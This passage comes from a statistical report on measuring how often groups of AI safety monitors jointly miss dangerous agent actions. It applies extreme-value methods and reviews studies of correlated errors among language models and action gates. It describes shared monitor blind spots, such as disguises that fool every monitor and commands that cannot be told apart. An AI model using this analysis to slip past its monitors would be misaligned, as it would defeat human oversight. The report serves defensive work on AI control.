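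Smith makes a similar point about rain gauges. If two gauges have identical records, the estimated θ is always exactly 1 and its standard error is zero, because standardising the records makes their averages equal. A formula that ignored the standardisation would report an error where there is none. Smith therefore used the jackknife, which leaves out one year at a time, refits each gauge's distribution and recalculates θ. The standard error is

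√[ (N − 1)/N × sum of (θ without one year − θ from all years)² ]

for N years. With 21 years of data, two groups of five neighbouring gauges had estimates of 2.1 (standard error 0.3) and 1.7 (0.2). For two groups of five widely scattered gauges, the estimates were 3.3 (0.6) and 3.5 (0.8). Twenty-one attacks would presumably leave an operator about as uncertain about a group of five monitors.

### Related cases

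Binomial intervals also assume the cases are independent. Suppose the 20,000 cases are 20 variations on each of 1,000 templates, and the 30 joint misses all come from two templates. The operator has then found two weaknesses, and the other joint misses are mostly repetitions. The failures Kim and colleagues found in arithmetic tests were similarly concentrated.

The usual remedy is to resample by group. The operator draws 1,000 templates at random with replacement, keeps all 20 variations of each, ranks the cases again and recalculates the count. Repeating this several thousand times shows how much the count depends on which templates happened to be in the data. If the cases are steps in attacks, each group is a whole attack.

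Even resampling templates is unreliable when only two are affected. About 13.5 per cent of the resamples will contain neither and so may have no joint misses, in which case the formula gives an infinite count. A rough alternative is to apply the binomial interval to templates. Finding two affected templates out of 1,000 is compatible with an average of between 0.24 and 7.2 per 1,000. At 15 joint misses per affected template, the effective count is between 1.13 and 1.87, a much wider interval than the 1.33 to 1.50 obtained by treating the cases as unrelated.

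Related cases do not necessarily bias the estimate. Boulin, Di Bernardino and colleagues (2023) prove in *Identifying regions of concomitant compound precipitation and wind speed extremes over Europe* that the rank count of θ still converges to the right value for daily weather if the dependence between days fades quickly enough as they get further apart. Their tests found strong evidence that successive days were related. Yuen, Stoev and Cooley (2020) found in *Distributionally Robust Inference for Extreme Value-at-Risk* that reducing clusters of extreme daily losses on American shares had almost no effect on the estimates for individual industries. Attack templates may affect the estimate more, since one template can supply most of the joint misses.

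### No joint misses

If no case is on all three lists, the estimated joint-miss rate is zero and the estimated effective count is infinite, but the data still give a lower limit on the count. When an event has not occurred in n independent cases, its rate is below about 3/n with 95 per cent confidence. For 20,000 cases, this bound is 1.5 in 10,000. The effective count is then at least 1.91 if each monitor misses 1 case in 100, and at least 1.27 if each misses 1 in 1,000.

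Showing that the count is at least k takes about 3/pᵏ cases without a joint miss. At p = 0.01, that is 3,000 cases for a count of 1.5, 30,000 for a count of 2 and 3 million for a count of 3. Three independent monitors would probably have no joint misses in the operator's 20,000 cases, but the same is true of many groups with a count well below 3.

Zeros also cause problems for the other estimates. Chiapino and colleagues point out that the estimated variance of the Hill-type estimate becomes infinite when no case is extreme for every variable, and that Peng's method fails when doubling the list adds no joint cases. In either situation, their algorithm stops looking for shared extremes in that group. This is sensible when there are thousands of groups to search, but an operator should not take the stop as evidence of independence. Lengthening the lists until joint misses appear does give a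 count, though only at a higher miss rate.

### Subgroups that contradict each other

Rank counts from one complete table are always consistent with each other. Each case appears on a particular set of lists, so the 290 cases on one list, 110 on two and 30 on three act like the triggers described earlier, and these counts cannot be negative. Yuen and colleagues prove the same for counts above a common threshold. They applied the method to daily losses in ten American industries, using the worst 2 per cent of days. Together, the ten industries counted as 3.15 independent industries, and pairs counted as between 1.26 and 1.61.

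Contradictions can appear when the operator estimates each subgroup separately, for example if one monitor did not score every case or different pairs have different cut-offs. The likelihood formula can also produce them, and R Documentation warns that the estimator in its software is not self-consistent.

Yuen and colleagues suggest replacing such estimates with the closest set that is possible. To find it, one searches for non-negative trigger frequencies whose implied θ values are closest to the estimates. The impossible pairwise values 1.1, 1.1 and 1.5 from earlier become 1.2, 1.2 and 1.4. The replacement makes the numbers usable in further calculations but doesn't show which estimate was wrong. A large correction is a reason to check the table for missing scores.

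A model fitted to pairs of monitors is also worth checking on the whole group, by counting the cases that every monitor misses. Smith made the same kind of check after fitting two spatial models to pairs of the scattered gauges. One model predicted that all ten would count as 7.1 independent gauges and the other predicted 6.7, compared with the direct estimate of 5.7 given earlier. Both models predicted less dependence than the direct estimate, but its standard error is too large to reject either of them.

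### The ceiling on θ

The rank count of θ cannot exceed the number of cases divided by the length of each list, because the lists together cannot include more distinct cases than there are. Boulin and colleagues prove this limit and also prove that the madogram estimate cannot exceed the number of maxima it uses.

In the example the ceiling is 20,000/200 = 100, far above 3, the number of monitors. The ceiling matters for small test sets. With 60 dangerous cases, five monitors and lists of 20, it is 60/20 = 3, so θ cannot exceed 3 even if the monitors are independent.

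The estimate is too low well before it reaches its ceiling. For ten independent monitors that each miss 10 per cent of cases, the ceiling is 10, but θ is only 6.5 because 65.1 per cent of cases are missed by at least one monitor. The exponent form of θ corrects for this. All ten monitors catch the other 34.9 per cent of cases, and log(0.349)/log(0.9) is 10. However, the exponent form is infinite if every case is missed by at least one monitor.

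Boulin and colleagues simulated independent variables that outnumbered the observations. In their largest simulation, with 1,000 observations, about 5,600 variables and lists of 50, the estimate reached its ceiling of 20. Their weather data covered 6,655 days and 10,556 locations, so they shortened the lists to 30 days when estimating θ for large groups. That raised the ceiling to 222 but also increased the variance.

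The ceiling makes monitors look more alike than they are, so an operator studying misses could suspect a shared weakness that doesn't exist. The count of joint misses has no such ceiling.

### Software

A spreadsheet is enough for the rank counts. For the other estimators, Belzile, Wadsworth and colleagues (2026) provide *mev*, a free R package. Its function `extcoef` offers the reciprocal mean, the likelihood estimator and the madogram, but only for pairs. The function `xdep.eta` estimates η, with confidence limits, using the Hill estimator or by fitting a standard distribution to the extremes (RDocumentation, *xdep.eta*). The package also has a graphical test of max-stability.

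`xdep.chi` estimates the shared fraction of misses for any number of monitors and draws a stability plot with confidence limits. According to RDocumentation's *xdep.chi*, the plot covers the 80th to the 99th percentile by default, or miss rates from 20 per cent down to 1 per cent. Operators have to extend this range to study rarer misses. They also have to reverse the suspicion scores before using the function, because it measures joint high values.

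By default, `xdep.chi` breaks ties at random, so when judges use only a few score values, the operator should choose cut-offs that do not split a group of tied cases.

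## Extending the estimate to failures too rare to observe

Operators often want miss rates far below those they can test. Suppose the operator with 20,000 dangerous cases wants each of the three monitors to miss only 1 case in 100,000 (p = 0.00001). At that rate, the test set would contain 0.2 misses per monitor on average and almost certainly no joint misses. The operator therefore has to extrapolate to find the threshold that gives each monitor this miss rate, and again to estimate how many misses the monitors will share at that rate.

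### Finding the thresholds

The usual tool for one monitor is the generalised Pareto distribution, which describes how far values go beyond a high level. Lescart, Kiriliouk and Naveau (2026), in *A sub-asymptotic model for bivariate threshold exceedances*, compare it to the normal distribution. Under mild conditions, averages of many observations tend towards a normal distribution, and the amounts by which observations exceed a high level tend towards a generalised Pareto distribution. For reversed scores, where high values are misses, the formula is

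chance of exceeding u + y = (chance of exceeding u) × (1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ)

Here u is a level with enough misses beyond it to measure, σ sets the scale and ξ determines how slowly the tail thins out. When ξ is 0, the last factor becomes exp(−y/σ).

Suppose a monitor's reversed score exceeds u in 1 case in 100. If ξ is 0, a monitor with its threshold 6.9σ above u misses 1 case in 100,000, but if ξ is 0.1, it misses about 5. When ξ is estimated from 200 misses, its standard error is about 0.07, so an error of 0.1 would not be surprising. The operator may therefore be wrong about p by a factor of five, even before considering overlap.

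### Continuing the example

The three monitors jointly missed 0.0015 of the cases at p = 0.01 and 0.0001 at p = 0.001, where the joint misses were a tenth of each monitor's misses. If the thresholds are right and that share is still a tenth at p = 0.00001, the joint-miss rate is 0.1 × 0.00001 = 0.000001.

Alternatively, the joint-miss rate might keep falling as fast as it did between those two levels. It fell by a factor of 15 while p fell by a factor of 10, which is a slope of log(15)/log(10) = 1.18. Two more tenfold reductions in p would divide the joint-miss rate by 15², or 225, giving about 0.0000004. Independent monitors would have a joint-miss rate of 10⁻¹⁵.

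All these calculations leave out cases that no monitor can detect, such as the earlier command that reads the same whether it deletes a production database or a test copy. Lowering the thresholds would stop that command only if the operator were willing to stop every routine deletion too. If such cases make up 5 in a million dangerous cases, the joint-miss rate cannot fall below 0.000005 at any workable threshold, yet nine out of ten test sets of 20,000 cases would contain none of them.

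| Assumption | Joint-miss rate at p = 0.00001 | Effective count |
|---|---|---|
| 5 in a million undetectable, a tenth of other misses shared | 0.0000055 | 1.05 |
| A tenth of misses shared | 0.000001 | 1.20 |
| Slope stays at 1.18 | 0.0000004 | 1.27 |
| Independence | 10⁻¹⁵ | 3 |

With undetectable cases, the shared fraction of misses rises from about 10 per cent at p = 0.001 to 55 per cent at p = 0.00001. No curve through the observed points would predict that rise. The two joint misses at p = 0.001 might be undetectable cases. If so, the floor is probably near 1 in 10,000, and the monitors cannot reach p = 0.00001.

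Whether the shared fraction levels off or keeps falling along the measured slope changes the estimate by a factor of only about two. Sampling error matters much more. The 95 per cent interval for the tail order κ ran from 1 to 1.95. Extrapolating from the joint-miss rate of 0.0015 at p = 0.01 down to p = 0.00001 gives a rate of 1.5 in a million if κ is 1 and 2 in a billion if κ is 1.95, a 700-fold range. Even the lower rate is about two million times the rate for independent monitors.

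### The dispute over max-stable models

In a max-stable model of misses, the shared fraction stays almost constant at very low miss rates unless the monitors are exactly independent. The main argument for such models is that max-stable distributions are the only possible limits for rescaled maxima. An operator with no data at p = 0.00001 has to assume some shape for the curve, and a shape that follows from a theorem seems better than an arbitrary one.

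Gabda, Towe and colleagues (2012), in *Discussion of "Statistical Modeling of Spatial Extremes"*, find this reasoning natural, since statisticians also rely on limit theory to extrapolate a single variable. But statisticians check the fit for single variables, and Gabda and colleagues knew of no comparable check for dependence. An analyst who extrapolates with a max-stable model has to assume that the dependence at observed levels holds for all more extreme events.

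Huser, Opitz and Wadsworth (2024), in *Modeling of spatial extremes in environmental data science*, argue that this assumption is usually wrong for environmental data and that researchers should abandon max-stable models in all but exceptional cases. They object that the theorem describes maxima over ever larger blocks, whereas a year of weather contains far fewer independent repetitions than days. They also object that a max-stable model of annual maxima implies the same dependence for 1,000-year maxima. In their four datasets, on sea temperature, air temperature, rainfall and wind, the sites shared a smaller fraction of their extremes as the extremes became rarer.

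A max-stable model fitted to such data estimates an average strength of dependence. According to Huser and colleagues, it then slightly underestimates joint extremes at fairly low levels and may grossly overestimate them far beyond the data. For example, the earlier pair of monitors with normal scores and a correlation of 0.5 share 13 per cent of their misses at a miss rate of 1 in 100. An operator who assumed the same share at a miss rate of one in a million would overestimate the joint-miss rate nearly 30-fold.

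The theoretical argument seems weaker still for a single decision by an AI agent, such as one command, because there is no series of repetitions over which to take a maximum. In a long attack, each monitor's highest score is a maximum over many steps, but if suspicious steps cluster, the number of effectively independent steps may be small.

Operators can test whether their monitors' maxima over long attacks are max-stable. Gabda and colleagues' test rescales the maxima so that, if they are max-stable, the highest value in any subgroup is distributed like a single variable's value shifted by log(θ). They estimate and remove this shift for many subgroups, then compare the pooled values with the expected distribution. In 1,000 simulated sets of normal data at 100 sites, the test correctly rejected max-stability for subgroups of two, three, four and 100, most clearly for 100. With less data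 or weaker dependence, a test on pairs alone would have missed the violation.

In *Large-sample tests of extreme-value dependence for multivariate copulas*, Kojadinovic, Segers and Yan (2011) developed formal tests of max-stability and studied their performance in simulations with two to five variables. Such tests can miss departures from max-stability when samples are small. In simulations for *New estimators of the Pickands dependence function* (2011), a test on 200 observations often failed to detect that normal and Student t dependence were not max-stable. In some cases, it rejected max-stability hardly more often than it would have if max-stability had held. Passing such a test with a few hundred attacks is therefore weak support for extrapolating.

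The possible errors also have different consequences. An operator who overestimates the joint-miss rate may pay for an unnecessary monitor or restrict an agent too much. An operator who wrongly assumes that the overlap fades may let an agent take actions that the monitors cannot make safe. This is a reason to plan with a constant shared fraction even if it is probably too pessimistic. If some cases are undetectable, however, it would still be too optimistic.

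### Whether monitors behave like weather

Gabda and colleagues suggest that dependence may weaken in extreme weather because the largest events concentrate their energy in a smaller area. There is no obvious equivalent for monitors. A disguise that hides an action from one monitor may hide it from all of them, and a better disguise doesn't necessarily fool fewer monitors.

A model by Huser and Wadsworth (2017), in *Modeling spatial processes with unknown extremal dependence class*, makes the question more precise. Applied to reversed scores, it has the form

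miss score = δ × (shared part) + (1 − δ) × (individual part)

The shared part could represent how well a case is disguised from every monitor, and the individual part how well it suits one monitor's weaknesses. Both parts follow the same exponential distribution. The monitors are asymptotically dependent if δ is above 1/2, because the shared part then dominates the rarest misses, and asymptotically independent otherwise.

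The change at δ = 1/2 is hard to see in data. For two monitors with independent individual parts, the model gives these shared fractions:

| Each monitor misses | Shared fraction, δ = 0.52 | Shared fraction, δ = 0.48 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 31% | 21% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 26% | 14% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 20% | 8% |
| Limit | 14% | 0% |

The shared fraction falls in both columns, but it eventually levels off when δ is 0.52. A falling fraction therefore does not by itself show that a common weakness will disappear. Huser and Wadsworth make the same point about environmental data.

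Financial markets may be a better comparison than weather because a single shock can affect several firms at once. *Nonparametric estimation of extremal dependence* (2014) tested three pairs of American shares for asymptotic independence. The test rejected it for the banks JP Morgan and Citibank, but not for JP Morgan and the technology company IBM. For Citibank and IBM, the result depended on how many days counted as extreme. Monitors built on the same language model might resemble the two banks, but that would need testing.

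The trigger model used earlier for alarms can also represent common shocks. Kiriliouk (2020), in *Hypothesis testing for tail dependence parameters*, calls it the Marshall–Olkin model and notes its use in credit risk. The shared fraction stays the same if shocks that defeat all the monitors become rarer only in proportion to p, and it rises if their frequency doesn't change when the operator lowers the thresholds. Monitors could therefore differ from weather in either of these ways.

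### Letting the data choose

*Log-Laplace Nuggets for Fully Bayesian Fitting of Spatial Extremes Models* (2026) calls distinguishing asymptotic dependence from asymptotic independence a central challenge, especially for extrapolation. Analysts traditionally chose one class and fitted a model that allowed only that class. Wadsworth and colleagues point out that the analysis then does not account for this choice, although the choice can change the extrapolation substantially. An interval from such a model is too narrow because the model treats the class as known.

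Huser and Wadsworth consider tests based directly on the shared fraction "almost useless in practice", because their uncertainty grows so quickly at high thresholds. They instead estimate δ and test whether it is above 1/2. In simulations with 1,000 and 2,000 observations, the test was more powerful with more data and with five variables rather than two, but increasing the number to ten added little. The rate of false rejections also differed from the intended 5 per cent. In this model, either the whole group is asymptotically dependent or every pair is asymptotically independent, so it would not suit the earlier group of two similar judges and a rule engine.

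Leonelli and Gamerman (2026), in *Self-thresholding angular-radial models of extremal dependence*, calculate a probability for each class. By default, they give asymptotic dependence a probability of 0.25 before seeing any data. They then simulated 8,000 observations from several known distributions:

| True distribution | True class | Probability of asymptotic dependence |
|---|---|---|
| Normal, correlation 0.5 | Independence | 0.60 |
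| Normal, correlation 0.9 | Independence | 0.82 |
| Logistic, α = 0.5 | Dependence | 0.77 |
| Student t, correlation 0.5 | Dependence | 0.97 |

The normal pair with a correlation of 0.9 thus appeared more likely to be asymptotically dependent than the logistic pair, which is. More data made little difference for pairs that are strongly dependent but asymptotically independent. Leonelli and Gamerman conclude that a low probability of asymptotic dependence is reliable evidence of asymptotic independence, while a high one only means that the data cannot rule out asymptotic dependence. This suits an operator, who needs strong evidence mainly before assuming that a common weakness fades.

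The size of the overlap may be uncertain even when the class seems clear. Using 732 days of fine-particle and ozone data from Beijing, Leonelli and Gamerman estimated a 0.96 probability that the two pollutants were asymptotically independent. Their model and two established alternatives agreed closely on how often both pollutants exceeded their 90th or 95th percentiles. At the 99th percentile, where no joint exceedance had occurred, the three models estimated shared fractions of 2.0 per cent, 1.1 per cent and almost zero.

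Lescart and colleagues' model also covers both classes, and they fit it with a neural network trained on simulated datasets. They show that data can be misleading in the opposite direction. In one asymptotically dependent example, the estimates could suggest asymptotic independence even at the 99.99th percentile, or a miss rate of 1 in 10,000. With 1,000 observations and a true η of 0.75, their 95 per cent intervals averaged 0.24 in width. An interval of that width centred on 0.75 covers tail orders from 1.15 to 1.59. After p falls from 0.01 to 0.00001, the joint-miss rates given by those two tail orders differ by a factor of 20.

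The choice of cut-off can matter nearly as much. For weekly rainfall maxima in Brussels and Nivelles, Lescart and colleagues estimated η as 0.85 using the weeks in which at least one site exceeded its 70th percentile, and as 0.66 using the 90th. The intervals overlap, but if monitors had the corresponding tail orders of 1.18 and 1.52, the same extrapolation would give joint-miss rates that differ tenfold. A generalised Pareto model predicted that the shared fraction would stay almost constant as the cut-off rose, but in the data it fell.

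Given these difficulties, Huser and colleagues recommend focusing on how quickly joint extremes become rarer instead of trying to identify the limiting class. An operator following this advice would report the joint-miss rate at the intended p under several plausible curves for that decline.

### When joint data are missing

Sometimes the operator knows each monitor's miss rate but has no cases that all of them scored. Every joint miss is also a miss by the best monitor, so

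joint-miss rate ≤ smallest single miss rate

If three monitors miss 1 case in 10, 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000, all three could miss the same case as often as 1 time in 1,000. Without further information, a safety case has to use that figure. Adding a fourth monitor lowers it only if that monitor's own miss rate is below 1 in 1,000.

Reliability engineers often use a less pessimistic assumption, the beta-factor model, which attributes a fixed share β of each component's failures to common causes. As PTC's *Beta Factor Model*, a software help page, explains, the model assumes that a common cause makes every component in the group fail, and it neglects the chance that several fail independently. Applied to monitors, it gives

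joint-miss rate = β × p

If β is 10 per cent and p is 0.01, the joint-miss rate is 0.001 however many monitors there are, much as in the earlier common-cause example. Setting β to 1 gives the worst case for monitors with equal miss rates.

In the 20,000-case example, the beta-factor model would overestimate how often all three monitors miss the same case if the operator estimated β from every shared miss. At p = 0.01, an average of 52 per cent of each monitor's misses were shared with at least one other monitor, so the model would predict a joint-miss rate of 0.0052. The observed rate was 0.0015, because most shared misses involved only two monitors.

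The risk-assessment handbook of the NRC, the American nuclear regulator, also covers more detailed models. One, the alpha-factor model, uses the fractions of failure events that involve exactly one component, exactly two, and so on. In the example, these fractions are 67, 26 and 7 per cent. But estimating them requires joint data, so they cannot replace a missing test.

A β of 10 per cent has no special justification for AI monitors, and a β measured at one threshold may not apply at another. For example, if 5 in a million dangerous cases are undetectable, they account for 0.05 per cent of a monitor's misses when its miss rate p is 0.01, but half when p is 0.00001.

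### How many cases a very low rate requires

An operator can avoid extrapolating by testing enough cases at the deployed thresholds. The earlier bound of 3/n comes from the chance of no joint misses in n independent cases, which is (1 − r)ⁿ for a joint-miss rate of r and falls to 5 per cent when n is about 3/r. It gives the following requirements:

| Joint-miss rate to rule out | Cases needed with no joint misses |
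|---|---|
| 0.00015 | 20,000 |
| 0.000001 | 3 million |
| 10⁻⁸ | 300 million |
| 10⁻¹⁰ | 30 billion |

Three independent monitors that each miss 1 case in 100 would have a joint-miss rate of one in a million, which is 150 times lower than the lowest rate that can be shown with 20,000 cases. Collecting 300 million dangerous cases at 10,000 a day would take 82 years.

The group also has to be much better than the target to be likely to pass. If its true joint-miss rate is exactly 10⁻⁸, it has only a 5 per cent chance of getting through 300 million cases without a joint miss. If its true rate is 10⁻⁹, the chance is 74 per cent. A single joint miss would raise the required number of cases to about 470 million. These figures assume unrelated cases, so 300 million variations on a few thousand templates would support a much weaker claim.

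Running the monitors in sequence makes such a test cheaper. Since a joint miss requires every monitor to miss, the operator can run the cheapest monitor on all the cases and pass only its misses to the next. If the cheapest monitor misses 1 case in 100, an expensive judge has to score 3 million cases instead of 300 million. The operator still has to find or generate 300 million dangerous cases, unless importance sampling can reduce the number.

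## What has been measured in AI models and safeguards

Measuring a very low joint-miss rate requires millions of cases, but published studies of shared errors in AI use between 63 and about 14,000. Most of them test models answering exam questions, not monitors judging dangerous actions, and in nearly all of them a single model fails in about 10% of cases or more.

### Agreement on wrong answers

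The study with the most models, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), compared 349 models on 12,032 multiple-choice questions from Hugging Face's leaderboard, and 71 models on 14,042 questions from Stanford's HELM leaderboard. It measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer on questions they both got wrong, rather than how often both got a question wrong. On HELM, pairs chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time on average, compared with 33 per cent for random choices among the three wrong options. On Hugging Face, the figures were 42 and 13 per cent. More accurate models agreed more on their errors, even after accounting for whether they shared a developer.

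These percentages don't measure how often both models are wrong. Two models could give the same wrong answer whenever both are wrong, yet both be wrong on only one question in 10,000. The measure is uninformative for monitors because there is only one wrong verdict on a dangerous action, so two monitors that both miss it always agree.

For one pair of models, the published figures are enough to determine the effective count. A Google model and one from the company Writer were both wrong on about 22 per cent of the HELM questions, and gave the same wrong answer to 99.87 per cent of those. They agreed even more often over all the questions, so each model's own error rate must also be close to 22 per cent, and the pair's effective count is almost exactly one. Kim, Garg and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between the two.

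They also simulated a job market, which gives something closer to a joint-miss rate. Each of 20 firms used a randomly chosen language model to rank the same applicants and interviewed the top quarter. About 20 per cent of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with 0.3 per cent if the rankings had been independent. The 20 firms were therefore equivalent to log(0.20)/log(0.75), or 5.6, independent firms, though some of them will have drawn the same model. Each firm also rejected 75 per cent of applicants, so these rejections are very far from rare misses.

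Stanford AIMS Lab's public dataset *Correlated Errors in LLMs (HELM MMLU)* records whether each of 71 models answered each of 13,868 questions correctly, so anyone can count the questions that all the models in any group got wrong. But the data give only one error rate per model, so they cannot show how the overlap between models' errors changes as errors become rarer.

### Three counts for nine judges

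*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* includes enough detail to compare three of the counts described earlier. Kohli had nine models from seven developers judge, for 1,000 pairs of sentences, whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. The correct answer was the one most often chosen by 100 people. The judges' error rates ranged from 28 to 36 per cent and averaged 32.5 per cent. All nine were wrong on 51 pairs and right on 290. Nine independent judges with the same average error rate would be expected to all be wrong on 0.04 pairs and all be right on 29.

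| Count | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Kish's effective sample size | 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) | 2.18 |
| Effective count for joint errors | log(0.051) / log(0.325) | 2.65 |
| Extremal coefficient θ at this error rate | log(0.29) / log(0.675) | 3.15 |

Kohli published only the first. The other two are calculated here from Kohli's figures.

The three counts can differ when the judges are neither independent nor identical. Kish's formula uses only the average correlation, 0.391, while the second count depends on how often all nine judges are wrong and the third on how often none is wrong.

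A single pair of judges shows why the effective count for joint errors differs from θ. If each judge has an error rate of 32.5 per cent, a correlation of 0.391 adds 8.6 percentage points to the chance that both are wrong and to the chance that both are right. This nearly doubles the chance that both are wrong, from 10.6 to 19.1 per cent, but raises the chance that both are right by only a fifth, from 45.6 to 54.1 per cent. The dependence therefore looks stronger when measured on the less likely event, and the effective count for joint errors is 1.47 while θ is 1.56.

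A failure rate of 32.5 per cent is too high to count as a tail, and at that rate the two definitions of θ give different values. At least one judge is wrong on 71 per cent of the pairs, and 0.71/0.325 is 2.18, which matches Kish's figure by coincidence. The ratio for nine independent judges would be only 2.99, and no group of any size could exceed 3.08, because the probability that at least one judge is wrong cannot exceed 100 per cent. The three counts in the table provide little evidence about judges that miss 1 case in 1,000.

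Many of the 51 joint errors are also debatable. Kohli drew the sentence pairs in equal numbers from three levels of human disagreement, and 36 of the 51 came from the level with the most disagreement. In 22 of them, fewer than half of the people chose the "correct" answer. These cases seem too ambiguous to compare with a command that wipes a database.

The panel was more accurate on another task but no more diverse by Kish's measure. Kohli asked the same nine models to pick the better of two answers in 1,000 cases from the RewardBench benchmark. The majority was right 92.7 per cent of the time, but the average correlation between the models' errors was 0.44 and the effective sample size was 1.99. If the models' hidden scores had been normally distributed with an unchanged latent correlation, the correlation between their yes/no errors should have fallen as errors became less common.

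### Sixty-seven models and 17 problems

Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, directly measured how often all the models fail on the same problem. The main test used 67 models from 21 developers and 330 problems from MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems without multiple-choice options. All 67 models were wrong on 17 problems, or 5.2 per cent.

The best model alone was wrong on 54. The other 66 together solved 37 of those, whereas one independent model as accurate as the best would have solved about 45. By this measure, the whole collection is equivalent to log(0.052)/log(0.164), or 1.64, independent models as accurate as the best one.

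Chen then asked whether errors in pairs could have predicted the 17 joint failures:

| Model of dependence, fitted to pairs | Predicted share of problems all 67 get wrong |
|---|---|
| Normal, one average correlation | 2.1% |
| Normal, a separate correlation for each pair | 2.3% |
| Clayton | 2.6% |
| Observed | 5.2% (95% interval 3.0 to 8.1%) |

The normal model is the one described earlier for monitors' scores. Its thresholds reproduce the AI models' error rates, and its latent correlations, which averaged 0.78, reproduce how often two AI models are both wrong.

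The average correlation between yes/no errors was only 0.53, and confusing it with the latent correlation has a large effect. A latent correlation of 0.5 produces a yes/no correlation of 0.33 if two models are each wrong half the time, and of 0.12 if each is wrong 1 time in 100. Entering a yes/no correlation as if it were latent therefore understates the dependence. When Chen did this with the 0.53, the normal model predicted that all 67 models would fail on 0.16 per cent of problems, and the observed rate was 32 times that prediction. An earlier version of the analysis had made this mistake. With the latent correlation, the observed rate is about 2.5 times the prediction.

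The normal model assumes that the fraction of errors two AI models share falls to zero as errors become rarer (χ = 0). Chen fitted the Clayton model, which drops this assumption, to test whether the assumption alone explains why the normal model fails. In that fit, two AI models share 69 per cent of their errors however rare errors become, but the Clayton prediction was hardly better than the normal model's. One reason is that each doubling of the group size multiplies the limiting shared fraction by 0.69, so for 67 AI models it is only about 10 per cent.

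### A common-mode share

Chen's explanation is that some problems defeat every model. Suppose that a share π of problems does so, and that on the rest the models fail independently at rate a. With k models,

all-wrong rate = π + (1 − π) × aᵏ

This is the common cause described at the start of the report, written in different notation. As k grows, the all-wrong rate levels off at π, while the normal model's prediction keeps falling towards zero. The ratio of the observed rate to the predicted rate should therefore rise with group size. Chen tested this on random groups of different sizes drawn from the 67 models. The observed rate matched the prediction for pairs, as it must because the model is fitted to pairs, and the median ratio rose to 2.5 for the full collection.

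Taken literally, though, the formula predicts too many joint failures. If all models have the same error rate, it implies

π / (1 − π) = yes/no correlation × error rate / (1 − error rate)

The average error rate must be at least 16.4 per cent, the best model's rate. With a yes/no correlation of 0.53, π must then be at least 9.4 per cent, which is above the top of the interval for the observed rate. The data lie between the two statistical models. A smaller common-mode share combined with ordinary correlation on the remaining problems could fit. Chen uses the formula to explain the direction of the error, not its size.

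Seventeen joint failures is also a small sample. Chen's 90 per cent interval for the ratio of 2.5 runs from 1.7 to 3.4, which rules out chance as the whole explanation but does not account for errors in the answer key. A wrong reference answer makes all 67 models appear to fail, just as a harmless case labelled dangerous creates a false joint miss for monitors. The normal model with separate correlations predicts between seven and eight joint failures, so nine or ten wrong reference answers would explain the whole excess.

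Two further tests add a little evidence. On a harder set of 298 mathematics problems, all 67 models failed on 13. That is 8.3 times the normal model's prediction, but the ratio is high mainly because the fitted correlation was lower than for the first set. With the first set's correlation, it would have been 3.3. Chen also gave 63 programming problems to 18 models, keeping only problems for which the grader accepted a known correct solution, which removes most answer-key errors. All 18 models failed on five problems, whereas the normal model with separate correlations predicts about three. This excess is in the same direction, but it amounts to only about two problems.

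### Lucky answers

The joint failures disappeared when the models could choose from a list of answers. On 130 questions from GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, Chen found none that all 52 models got wrong. When 18 models had to answer without the options, all of them failed on 10 of 79 questions. Part of the difference comes from having fewer models, and part depends on the grading. A panel of five language models graded the answers by majority vote. The number of joint failures was 19 when all five had to mark an answer correct, and 3 when only one had to.

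Guessing explains much of this. Among 52 models that do not know the answer, one will nearly always pick the right letter by chance. When a large group of models all fail a multiple-choice question, they probably share a wrong belief. In *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024), all 37 models tested were wrong on 160 of more than 12,000 questions, and each of the 160 had ten options. If all 37 models guessed at random, they would all miss such a question only 2 per cent of the time, so guessing would produce 160 joint failures only if there were nearly 8,000 questions that none of the models could answer.

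*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports a more direct sign of shared beliefs. When the models it tested answered a question wrongly, they chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average. All 15 models were wrong together on 1.6 per cent of questions, while the best model was wrong on 9.5 per cent. The group is therefore equivalent to 1.76 independent models, each as accurate as the best one.

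Tests without answer options are probably a better guide to monitors than multiple-choice tests. Although monitors choose between yes and no, one whose threshold allows only 1 false alarm in 100 will rarely raise a correct alarm by guessing.

### False claims that two models accept

A model that accepts a false claim resembles a monitor that lets a dangerous action through. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) compares 15 models' written verdicts on true and false claims from five datasets with the verdicts of probes inside the same models. After the written verdicts were adjusted to accept the same share of claims overall as the probes did, two models both accepted 13.3 per cent of false claims on average, compared with 9.1 per cent for their probes.

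The probes' advantage came from accuracy, since their errors were slightly more correlated than those of the written verdicts (0.28 on average, compared with 0.25). In a rough calculation that gives every pair the average correlation and the average rate of joint acceptance, a single written verdict would accept 29 per cent of false claims and a single probe 21 per cent. A pair of written verdicts would then be worth about 1.6 independent ones and a pair of probes about 1.5, so a second probe would add slightly less than a second written verdict.

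Gorbett and colleagues also show how to find some joint errors without knowing the right answers. They pair each claim with its opposite, such as "sixty-one is larger than seventy-two" and "sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two". Exactly one is true, so two models that each accept both claims share an error, whichever claim is false. The rate at which this happens is a lower limit on the joint-error rate. If the individual error rates are known, it also gives an upper limit on the effective count.

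The limit can be weak, because two models that both reject the true claim and accept the false one are consistent, so they pass the check just as two correct models would. After correction for the models' tendency to say yes, the check caught 30 to 78 per cent of the joint errors in written verdicts and 5 to 77 per cent of those made by probes. Consistency training would presumably make the check even less useful, since the training removes contradictions faster than errors.

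### Safeguards on the same dangerous cases

Yang's study of gates for agents' actions comes closest to what an operator needs. It includes 560 actions that should be blocked, and five monitors judged every one of them: a rule engine with 174 text patterns and four language-model judges. If a referral to a human counts as a miss, the monitors individually missed between 10 and 19 per cent. Their joint misses were as follows:

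| Group | Joint misses out of 560 | Effective count | Count under complete overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two judges (six pairs) | 27 to 53 | 1.22 to 1.44 | 1.02 to 1.17 |
| Rule engine and one judge (four pairs) | 7 to 14 | 1.86 to 2.09 | 1.01 to 1.09 |
| Four judges | 19 | 1.65 | 1.13 |
| Rule engine and four judges | 2 | 2.77 | 1.14 |

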